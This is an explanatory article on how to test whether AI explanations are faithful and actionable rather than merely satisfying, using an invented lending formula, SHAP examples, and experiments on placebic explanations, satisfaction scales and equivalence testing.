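# How to test whether an AI explanation is correct and actionable, not merely satisfying

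## What it means for an explanation to be correct, actionable or merely satisfying

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It exists largely because more accurate models tend to be more complex. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. An explanation of such a model may be a chart that ranks the inputs by importance, a written paragraph, or a description of what happens inside the model as it runs. A borrower whom a bank has turned down wants an explanation that shows what to change, while a developer wants one that helps find the cause of an error.

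Researchers often judge explanations by satisfaction ratings, in which users report, usually on a 5- or 7-point scale, how pleasing, clear or helpful an explanation was. But people can like an explanation that is false or has no content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found that participants in an experiment on retirement benefits rated empty and informative explanations as equally satisfying. Anyone who wants to test for more than satisfaction has to define what else they are testing for, and a small invented lender can illustrate most of that definition.

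### One refusal and four explanations

Suppose a lender scores each applicant with this formula, where income and debt are in thousands and age is in years:

score = income − 0.5 × debt + 0.2 × (age − 40)

The lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant with an income of 38, a debt of 20 and an age of 40 scores 38 − 10 + 0 = 28, so the lender refuses. Here are four things the refusal letter might say.

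| Explanation | What the formula gives | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our criteria" | 28 is below 30, as the refusal already implied | Placebic |
| "Your employment history is short" | Employment is not in the formula, so a longer history leaves the score at 28 | Plausible but false |
| "Ten more years of age would bring approval" | 38 − 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 30 | Faithful but useless to the applicant |
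| "Paying off 4 of debt would bring approval" | 38 − 0.5 × 16 + 0 = 30 | Faithful and actionable |

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the reader no new information. Shymanski and colleagues describe such statements as restating known facts or tautologies. The first sentence in the table is true, which is partly why this type is hard to spot.

The second sentence is plausible because it sounds right to a reader, but it is not faithful because it is wrong about what drove the model's output. The distinction comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The applicant may well have a short employment history, and lenders often do care about that, but it played no part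 in this refusal. Someone who believed the letter might stay in the same job for two years, reapply with the same income and debt, and score 28.4, with the whole gain coming from being two years older.

The third sentence is faithful, but the applicant can do nothing with it except wait. The fourth describes recourse, a change that a person can make to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. It is actionable because it lets its reader make a better decision, prediction or change than they could without it. The fourth is still incomplete, since raising income by 2 would have worked equally well (40 − 10 = 30), and it assumes that the lender will still use the same formula when the applicant returns. Whether such advice works when people follow it is a separate question.

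How useful an explanation is depends largely on who reads it. The sentence about age doesn't help the applicant, but an auditor checking how the lender treats younger people would find it the most useful of the four. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts research on a model's workings as actionable when it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made, and asks researchers to say who is supposed to act. It also treats actionability as a matter of degree, based on how precisely the action is specified and how much evidence there is that it does any good. "Reduce your debt" would rank below "pay off 4 of debt" on precision, and both would rank low on evidence until somebody had tried them.

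An explanation is persuasive if it makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses "plausibility" and "persuasiveness" for a single property, but they are worth distinguishing because an explanation can sound reasonable without changing anyone's decision. For example, a loan officer might review refusals before the letters go out. If the remark about employment history makes the officer approve sound and mistaken refusals alike, it is persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

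US law on credit decisions makes some of the same distinctions. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets the rules for refusal letters. A lender may not simply cite its "internal standards or policies", which rules out the placebic letter. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so a false letter is unlawful too. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter could give only "length of residence" as the reason, so a lawful reason can be faithful and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do. Amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 dealt with other matters, such as disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

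European law goes somewhat further towards requiring actionable explanations. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an organisation must describe the procedure "actually applied" in a way the person can understand, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The third and fourth sentences in the table both do this, so the standard does not distinguish a change the applicant can make from one that nobody can make.

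### Two meanings of "correct"

People who call an explanation correct may mean that it is true of the model's reasons or of the task. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Camburu warns against confusing the two, because faithfulness concerns how the model makes its decisions, and a sound argument for solving the task is independent of that process.

An explanation can be true and useful without showing how the AI reached its answer. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment in which online workers practised chess puzzles while a program recommended the best moves. Some workers read placebic comments, which gave no real reason for the move, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Others read comments such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both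 pieces at once. Anyone can confirm the second comment by looking at the board, and a learner can use it to look for forks in later games. But the researchers wrote these comments themselves, so the comments are not evidence of how the program chose its moves.

The lender is trying to predict who will repay, so an explanation can be right or wrong about the lender's formula and, separately, about credit risk. If heavy debt makes default more likely, an explanation that names debt is correct about both. If age has no bearing on repayment, the sentence about age is true of the formula but misleading about credit risk. If people with short employment histories default more often, the sentence about employment is true of credit risk but false about this refusal. An explanation that attributed the refusal to the day of the week the applicant applied would presumably be wrong about both.

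A faithful explanation can therefore accompany a wrong answer. Suppose a clerk typed a debt of 20 when the applicant owed only 2. The correct score is 38 − 1 = 37, and the lender should have approved. "Paying off 4 of debt would bring approval" is still a faithful account of the refusal, and it is the only one of the four explanations that would prompt the applicant to call the lender. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring faithfulness against answers or reasons that humans marked as right. Such a score rewards explanations for matching what people think the model should have done, but incorrect predictions need faithful explanations as much as correct ones do.

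Researchers do not use the word "correct" consistently. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" to mean faithfulness, but it reviews an earlier experiment on identifying birds in which an "incorrect" explanation was one that did not fit the picture. A finding that correct explanations help people could therefore concern either property, and a reader has to check how the experimenters made the incorrect ones.

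An explanation can also be actionable without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on. The sentence about age, by contrast, is faithful but not actionable for the applicant, so faithfulness and actionability have to be tested separately.

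### Where explanations come from

The lending formula needs no special method, because anyone can read it. Lundberg and Lee likewise say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. An explanation of a larger model has to approximate it, which loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Three kinds of approximation matter most here.

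A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The best-known method is Lundberg and Lee's SHAP. It starts from a base value, the output one would expect knowing nothing about the case. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. Because the order can affect the result, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The base value and the scores then add up to the model's output.

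For a formula like the lender's, if the features are independent of one another, each SHAP score is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average applicant has an income of 45, a debt of 10 and an age of 45, the base value is 45 − 5 + 1 = 41. The refused applicant's income then contributes 1 × (38 − 45) = −7, debt contributes −0.5 × (20 − 10) = −5, and age contributes 0.2 × (40 − 45) = −1. The total is 41 − 13 = 28, which matches the formula's score for this applicant.

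Income looks like the main reason, but that depends on the comparison group. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes a similar calculation for choosing which reasons to put in a refusal letter, and allows comparison either with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the second group has the same average debt and age but an average income of 35, for a score of 31. Income now contributes +3, and debt, still at −5, becomes the main reason. Both lists are faithful to the formula, but the applicant can't work out from either one how much debt to pay off without also knowing the weight and the pass mark.

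SHAP also comes in two versions that can disagree about whether a feature mattered at all. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to predict death within five years from four facts about a person, not including body mass index. One version of SHAP, which breaks the links between features, correctly gave body mass index a score of zero. The other version infers unknown features from known ones, and it gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model did use. In the same way, a chart for the invented lender could show a bar for employment history. Chen and colleagues do not think either version is wrong in general. When the goal was to find the genes behind a drug response, the second version found more of the true ones. For applicants to a real lending site, changing the features ranked highest by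 the first version lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by the second.

A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. It is easy to read and often convincing, but the model generates it as it does any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches whatever produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg made this point about an earlier design, in which a separate component learned to write explanations from human examples. They argued that such training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. Plausibility and faithfulness may still be correlated to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of several models' explanations and compared the ratings with a measure of faithfulness based on the models' internal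 workings. The correlation was positive on both sets of questions tested, though the sample was small. Even so, a trend across models is weak evidence that a particular explanation is faithful.

The third kind is a reading of a model's internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. In the lending formula, the counterpart is the 10 points subtracted for debt. An investigator could find that number and change it to 8, which should raise the score to 30. Orgad and colleagues describe the same test for a language model that sorts lists. If someone claims to have found the component that compares two items, interfering with it should swap those items and change nothing else. Such work usually requires direct access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

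### Three ways of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. This division is still commonly used.

The most demanding tests put real users on real tasks. For example, doctors use the explanation to make diagnoses, or borrowers use it to try to get a loan. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this approach when a researcher has a specific application in mind, and they suggest comparing the results with how well human-written explanations help people do the same task. The drawback is that specialists are expensive and scarce.

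Tests with people on simplified tasks are cheaper and can draw on many more participants. A researcher might show volunteers several of the lender's decisions with explanations, then ask them to predict the decision on a new applicant. This tests simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict a model's outputs on other inputs. Volunteers might also say what would have to change for a refusal to become an approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim include a third task, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. Although it involves human participants, that task measures preference rather than usefulness, so it has much the same weakness as a satisfaction rating.

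Some tests use computation alone, without people. For the lender, a program could run a counterfactual check by changing the debt, running the formula again and seeing whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. Faithfulness mostly has to be tested without people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Other tests without people measure a stand-in for clarity, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question.

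An explanation can score better on a test that doesn't involve people without helping people understand more. Baer and colleagues showed 200 participants charts with highlighting meant to mark the part of a curve behind a simulated AI's decision, and varied how much of the highlighting was in the right place. Participants predicted the decisions less well when 70% of it was in the right place than when all of it was, but lowering the share to 55% made no further meaningful difference. Even when all the highlighting was in the right place, some participants did little better than chance.

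## What satisfaction ratings record and what they miss

Researchers who doubt satisfaction ratings often start from a psychology experiment. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) reported it in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, which introduced the idea of placebic information. An experimenter in a New York university library waited until someone was about to use the photocopier, then asked to go first.

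### The photocopier experiment

The experimenter asked 120 people in one of three ways. Some heard only "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a placebic reason, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier. The rest heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

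| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Placebic | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, unless the favour is large enough to make them think about what the other person said.

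The evidence for this is thin. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when they heard the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 when they heard no reason. In *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pooled the small and large favours and found that 50% of people agreed with the empty reason and 37.5% with none. The 12.5-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 11 points. For small favours alone, the gap is 33 points with a standard error of 14. That is statistically significant by the usual test, but it is only one of many comparisons the researchers could have made. The evidence that empty reasons work for small favours but fail for large ones is even weaker. Also, one of the two experimenters knew what the researchers hoped to find.

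In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) later tried to repeat the experiment at copying machines, using other reasons, and did not reproduce the result. People complied less when the reason was within the asker's control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("because I feel really sick"), so they were evidently listening. Two further studies also failed to reproduce the original result, but Folkes had changed the wording and conditions, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one popular books usually draw from the experiment, that a meaningless reason works as well as a good one.

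Langer and colleagues also measured compliance and did not ask people how satisfying they found the reason. At most, they showed that an empty reason can be persuasive when little is at stake.

### Empty and irrelevant explanations from software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten read placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs, and saw the algorithm's certainty for each recommendation.

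Afterwards, 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 in the placebic group and all 10 in the group with real explanations. The answers about understanding are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because 8 people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, but only 6 people with real explanations did. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while 4 people in each of the other groups did.

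With groups this small, Eiband and colleagues reported counts and medians and ran no significance tests. One of their placebic texts was also not quite empty, because it promised that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation". People without explanations did not see this promise. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation.

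People do mark an explanation down when they can see something wrong with it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, where 60 students saw a simulated program label 40 pictures as cats or dogs with either 95% or 70% accuracy. About a third saw only the labels. Another third also saw red boxes over features such as eyes, ears and snouts, supposedly the parts of the picture the program had used. The rest saw boxes over the background or nondescript patches of fur.

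Students who had seen the irrelevant boxes expected the program to get fewer new pictures right than the other students did, even though each group had watched it make the same share of mistakes. They also rated their boxes as much worse explanations. Students who had seen sensible boxes thought no better of the program than those who had seen only labels.

The two experiments suggest that readers notice when an explanation clashes with what they already know, but may not notice when it contains no information. Anyone can see that a tree in the background does not make an animal a cat, but few people know what information a nutrition algorithm needs. A clash is not evidence that the explanation is false, because, as Nourani and colleagues point out, a real program might well rely on the grass behind an animal. The box over the grass would then be the faithful explanation, and users would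 be rating it lower for revealing a fault in the program.

### What a satisfaction scale asks

One of the more prominent scales comes from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, who define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users state how far they agree with eight statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Typical statements are that the explanation:

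- "has sufficient detail"
- "seems complete"
- "is useful to my goals"
- shows how accurate the tool is
- "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool

Users can best judge whether an explanation seems complete to them. To judge whether it shows how accurate the tool is, they need to know the tool's actual accuracy, and users who have never seen a record of its errors can give only an impression. An applicant who received the hypothetical lender's false letter about a short employment history could honestly agree with most of the eight statements.

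Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones by asking eight volunteers to rate explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher, but with so few raters the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. Because the bad explanations had several flaws at once, this test can't show whether people would notice a fluent explanation that was false or empty. The evidence for rival scales is not obviously better. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), one of them, the System Causability Scale, has been validated only in a single small pilot study in medicine.

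Asking people to rate more qualities of an explanation may not add much information. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of 30 scenarios and found that scores for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust mostly rose and fell with overall satisfaction. Good explanations may tend to be good in every respect, or people may form one general impression and report it several times.

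Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale to be used alongside other measures. Their paper and its 2023 journal version, *Measures for explainable AI*, both treat users' understanding, their trust and their performance with the system as separate things to measure.

### An experiment on retirement benefits

Shymanski and colleagues collected ratings and measured performance in the same experiment, which was about Social Security, the US public pension. People who start claiming it later receive more each month, so someone who will live a long time usually gains by waiting. Participants read about imaginary single people and couples, including how long each person would live, and chose the age at which each should start claiming. The researchers took the correct answers from a public online calculator.

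The experiment included 189 US residents, recruited online and split into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best filing ages after each one. One group saw nothing more, another also read placebic explanations, and the third read actionable ones. Everyone then chose 18 filing ages across ten new scenarios, without explanations. The bonus for each choice shrank by a quarter of its maximum for every year of error.

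A typical placebic explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The screen had already shown that 70 was the best age, so this added no information. The actionable explanation of the same scenario began "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", reasoning that a reader could apply to the next case. Some actionable explanations contained rules that few participants could have guessed, such as "Spousal benefits do not increase past 67".

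| Group | Mean error in practice (years) | Mean error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the actionable group's average error was about half a year smaller than the placebic group's. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the two kinds of explanation worked equally well (p = .0025). But the actionable group's average error was only 0.35 years smaller than that of the group with no explanations, and that difference was not statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .073).

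The actionable group earned more bonus pay than either of the other groups. The two measures can disagree because any estimate off by four years or more earned nothing, however large the error. Whether actionable explanations beat no explanation in this experiment therefore depends on the measure. Every group improved between practice and test, presumably because seeing the right answers taught people something even without an explanation. The best group was still off by two and a half years on average.

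After the test, participants answered a survey on a 7-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers into three measures: satisfaction with the practice section, satisfaction with the AI agent, and explanatory power (how much the explanations seemed to help). People who had seen no explanations answered only the questions about practice. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that placebic explanations would satisfy people more than no explanations, but the two groups' satisfaction with practice did not differ significantly (p = .61).

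The finding that people were equally satisfied with empty and informative explanations concerns only satisfaction with the agent. That measure used three statements. One was about satisfaction with the agent's explanations, and the other two were about enjoying the agent and the collaboration. Someone could enjoy both agents equally and still think one explained things better.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

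An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups are the same and checks whether the data are surprising enough to reject that assumption. If they are not, the groups may be the same, or the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference. To claim that two groups are the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that they differ.

The researcher first fixes a margin, below which a difference would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher may call the groups equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions. If the two averages differ by d, the standard error is SE and the margin is m, the figure that decides the matter is

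(m − d) / SE

and in an experiment of this size it has to exceed about 1.66. The figure for the other direction, (m + d) / SE, is always at least as large.

Suppose two groups' average ratings differ by 0.1 and the equivalence margin is 0.5. In a large study with a standard error of 0.2, an ordinary test gives 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, well below the value of about 2 that counts as significant. The equivalence test gives (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 2, so the groups are equivalent within the margin. In a small study with a standard error of 0.4, the ordinary test gives 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the difference is again not significant. But the equivalence test gives only (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 1, so we can't tell whether the groups are equivalent.

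Shymanski and colleagues used a margin of 0.5 points to compare ratings from the placebic and actionable groups.

| Measure | Test for a difference | Test for equivalence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | p = .84 | p = .048 | Equivalent |
| Satisfaction with practice | p = .45 | p = .25 | Unresolved |
| Explanatory power | p = .09 | p = .42 | Unresolved |

Equivalence held for only one of the three measures, and narrowly. The statistics in the paper imply that average satisfaction with the agent differed by about 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.27. With a margin of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the test statistic would have been (0.4 − 0.05) / 0.27 = 1.3, and the groups would not have counted as equivalent. The only reason the researchers give for choosing 0.5 is that the answers were on a 7-point scale.

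The same arithmetic implies that people rated the actionable explanations about 0.44 points higher for explanatory power. That could be chance, but a larger experiment might well show that people notice some of the difference in quality when asked whether an explanation helped them.

The equivalence tests on performance were clearer. People who read placebic explanations and people who read none had equivalent test error, to within half a year, and equivalent bonus pay, to within a tenth of the maximum. People seem to have learned nothing from the placebic explanations.

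### An experiment with chess puzzles

In the earlier chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues gave online workers up to ten practice puzzles, with recommended moves after mistakes, and then five test puzzles without help. They scored each attempt as 1 / √(moves × seconds), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. Every puzzle required two moves, so someone who found both in 50 seconds without a mistake would score 1 / √(2 × 50) = 0.1.

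| Group | Mean score in practice | Mean score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | .119 | .110 |
| Placebic | .130 | .102 |
| Actionable | .126 | .129 |

The placebic group had the highest average score during practice, when it could use the program's recommendations, and the lowest in the test. The actionable group maintained its score when the help stopped. For someone who makes no mistakes, a score of .129 means solving a puzzle in about 30 seconds, and .102 means about 48 seconds. In the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (p = .024), but its lead over people with no explanations was not significant.

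These averages leave out almost half of the 371 attempts participants made at the test puzzles. The researchers kept only what they considered genuine attempts, dropping any that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. That left 208 attempts by 70 people. The same rule removed only 26 of the 959 practice attempts.

The filter removed 43% or 44% of the test attempts in every group, so it does not seem to have favoured any of them. But many of the discarded attempts were probably failures, so the comparison shows how fast people solved the puzzles they could solve, but not whether good explanations helped them solve more. The 208 attempts also provide less information than attempts by 208 different people would, because each person contributed about three.

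None of the three survey measures differed significantly between groups. Shymanski and colleagues took this as support for their prediction that placebic and actionable explanations are equally satisfying, but they reported no equivalence test, so the conclusion does not follow. Only 32 people in the placebic group and 35 in the actionable group answered the survey, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Their prediction that placebic explanations would be more satisfying than none failed here too. If anything, people with no explanations seemed the most satisfied. The researchers suspect the explanations annoyed people because most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

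### Why ratings miss quality

One account of these findings is that people like to see an explanation of any kind. The nutrition app results fit that account, but the two experiments by Shymanski and colleagues don't, because neither found placebic explanations significantly more satisfying than none. This is probably the least well supported of the arguments against ratings.

There is better evidence that readers often cannot judge an explanation's content. Hardly any participants in the retirement experiment described themselves as experts on Social Security, so most had little to compare an explanation with. In the chess experiment, people's ratings of their own skill did not correlate with how well they played. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that participants could not tell which explanations were powerful, even though they benefited from them. Faithfulness is even harder to judge,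 and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that readers cannot do so by inspecting the explanation.

Ratings also partly reflect how well people have just done. In the retirement experiment, participants with smaller test errors were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −.39) and gave the explanations more credit (r = −.32). They took the survey after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus after every choice, so those who had just earned a good bonus probably thought better of the practice and explanations. The correlations could also arise because some people got more out of the practice, which would both reduce their errors and give them good reason to be satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues note that ratings were more closely related to people's own performance than to the type of explanation they had read.

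Satisfaction with the agent did not have this problem, but it was no more useful, because it had almost no correlation with error (r = −.07). It would have given a developer no reason to choose the set of explanations that worked over the other set.

Even people who are trying to be accurate tend to overestimate how much they understand. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people think they know how a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among users of SHAP in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They trained a model to predict loan defaults from seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet, with facts that raised the predicted risk shaded red and facts that lowered it shaded blue. At several points, they rated their understanding of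 the model from 1 to 7.

Of the participants, 107 worked alone online. Their average rating was 4.33 after they saw the predictions without explanations and 4.75 after they explored the shaded version. It barely changed when they wrote down how they thought the model worked, or when they answered eight questions about what the model would predict for other requests. Then they saw their results, and the average fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanations. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, while guessing would have produced 1.86.

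Another 40 people took part with a moderator present. They spent longer on the tasks but answered only 2.85 questions correctly on average. Their ratings dropped earlier than those of the online participants, falling from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to put their understanding into words. Chromik and colleagues think the online participants relied more on quick impressions and did not notice the gaps in their understanding until they saw their results.

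This could happen even if the SHAP scores were correct. Each set of scores explains one prediction, but participants had to work out from a few dozen sets how the model would treat everybody, including cases where one fact changes the effect of another. The experiment shows that feeling more informed by an explanation is poor evidence of being able to predict the model. It does not show that the explanations were useless, because everyone who answered the prediction questions had seen them. The illusion may not be confined to charts. In a conference poster, *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov (2025) reported that using ChatGPT magnifies it.

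The timing of a survey affects what its ratings mean. People who answer right after reading an explanation may report an understanding they do not have, while people who answer after seeing their test results may base their ratings on those results.

### What ratings are good for

Asking users is the best way to learn whether an explanation confused them, whether it was too long and whether they would want to see another. This matters because people may not read an explanation they find tiresome, however accurate it is. In the chess experiment, the survey gave the researchers reason to suspect that the explanations were annoying, which the test scores alone would not have suggested.

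Sometimes the user mostly wants reassurance. Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know that a prescription chosen by software treats the right illness, but has no interest in the chemistry. They consider a placebic explanation suitable in such a case. Asking whether the patient was satisfied would be a reasonable way to test that explanation, but it would not test whether the software had chosen the right drug.

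Experts' ratings may also be more informative than novices'. Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests this, though their own participants were mostly novices and they call for more research. The idea is plausible because a pensions adviser, for example, would recognise at once that "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits" explains nothing.

But experts in a subject don't necessarily know how a particular model makes its decisions. An experienced loan officer might well rate the lender's false letter highly, because a short employment history is a believable reason for refusing a loan.

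## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare the explanation with

A testable claim about an explanation specifies the reader, the task, the outcome and the smallest difference that would matter. "This explanation is good" is too vague to test because it leaves out what the explanation is good for. For the invented lender, the claim might be that loan officers who see an AI's advice with an explanation will decide correctly at least 5 percentage points more often than officers who see only the advice.

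The figure of 5 points should come from the costs. Suppose an explanation takes two minutes to read and a wrong decision costs the lender the equivalent of 40 minutes of an officer's time. To break even, the explanation must prevent one mistake in every 20 applications, which is a gain of 5 points. If an experiment puts the true gain between 6 and 12 points, the claim passes. If the range is −1 to 3, it fails. If the range is 1 to 9, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

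Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of people deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. They need to know roughly how common delays are, how the information on the screen relates to delays, and how the researchers will score each choice. Otherwise people guess at different goals, and the researchers can't tell whether someone decided poorly or was pursuing a different goal. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

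### An explanation as a means to a decision

Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that the field has never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. Hullman sees an explanation as a means to a decision, valuable to the extent that it improves that decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) states this argument mathematically, which lets researchers estimate the most an explanation could achieve before they recruit participants.

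The estimate uses an imaginary ideal reader, who knows how the available information relates to outcomes and always makes the best choice. Suppose that 60 of the lender's last 100 borrowers repaid and 40 defaulted, and that each correct decision scores a point. An ideal reader who knows only those totals approves everyone and scores 60. Now suppose the files show that 50 borrowers had low debt, of whom 45 repaid, and 50 had high debt, of whom 15 repaid. The ideal reader approves the low-debt group, refuses the high-debt group and scores 45 + 35 = 80. The most anyone can gain from the files is

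80 − 60 = 20 points

and no explanation computed from the files can take readers who rely on them past an average of 80.

The next step is a small pilot in which officers see the AI's advice without explanations. If they already decide correctly 70% of the time, an explanation could add up to 10 points. At 78%, it could add only 2, less than the 5 points the lender needs, so there would be no reason to run the full experiment.

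Guo and colleagues also prove that the ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction, because the reader already has all the information it contains. Such an explanation can help only people who don't make full use of that information. The arithmetic has two exceptions. Officers who have met the applicant may know things that aren't in the file, so they could exceed the ceiling. Officers who start below 60 could gain more than 20 points, but the lender could achieve some of that gain by telling them how many borrowers repay.

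With real data, the main difficulty is that no two X-rays or documents are identical. An ideal reader who had seen each one before would know every outcome, so the ceiling would be a meaningless 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the result on cases they held back. In one example, a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy scores 1 for finding the disease, 0 for a needless biopsy and 0.5 for ordering none. The patients' data could raise the ideal reader's average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the reader could score without the data.

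They also looked back at an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost nothing people had not already worked out, and none raised accuracy by more than about a percentage point. The researchers say their method would have predicted this.

A commenter on Hullman's post objected that people may care about things the score leaves out. For example, an AI might correctly tell a student that she is likely to regret majoring in physics. If it explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Her decision would score worse but not necessarily be a mistake. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the score is wrong. The framework also allows for faithfulness, since an auditor of the lender's formula needs a faithful explanation.

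### What each comparison rules out

An explanation can only be better than something else, and the choice of comparison determines what the result means.

| Comparison | What the loan officer sees | What it rules out if the real explanation does better |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation or AI advice | The application | Officers do as well without the AI |
| The AI's answer alone | The application and "refuse" | The advice did all the work |
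| Placebic text | The advice and "the criteria were not met" | Any text would have helped |
| Another case's explanation | The advice and an explanation of a different refusal | A fluent, specific style was enough |
| The same facts without prose | The advice and a list of SHAP scores | The facts helped, but the writing added nothing |
| A deliberately false explanation | The advice and "employment history is short" | Officers benefit equally from true and false reasons |

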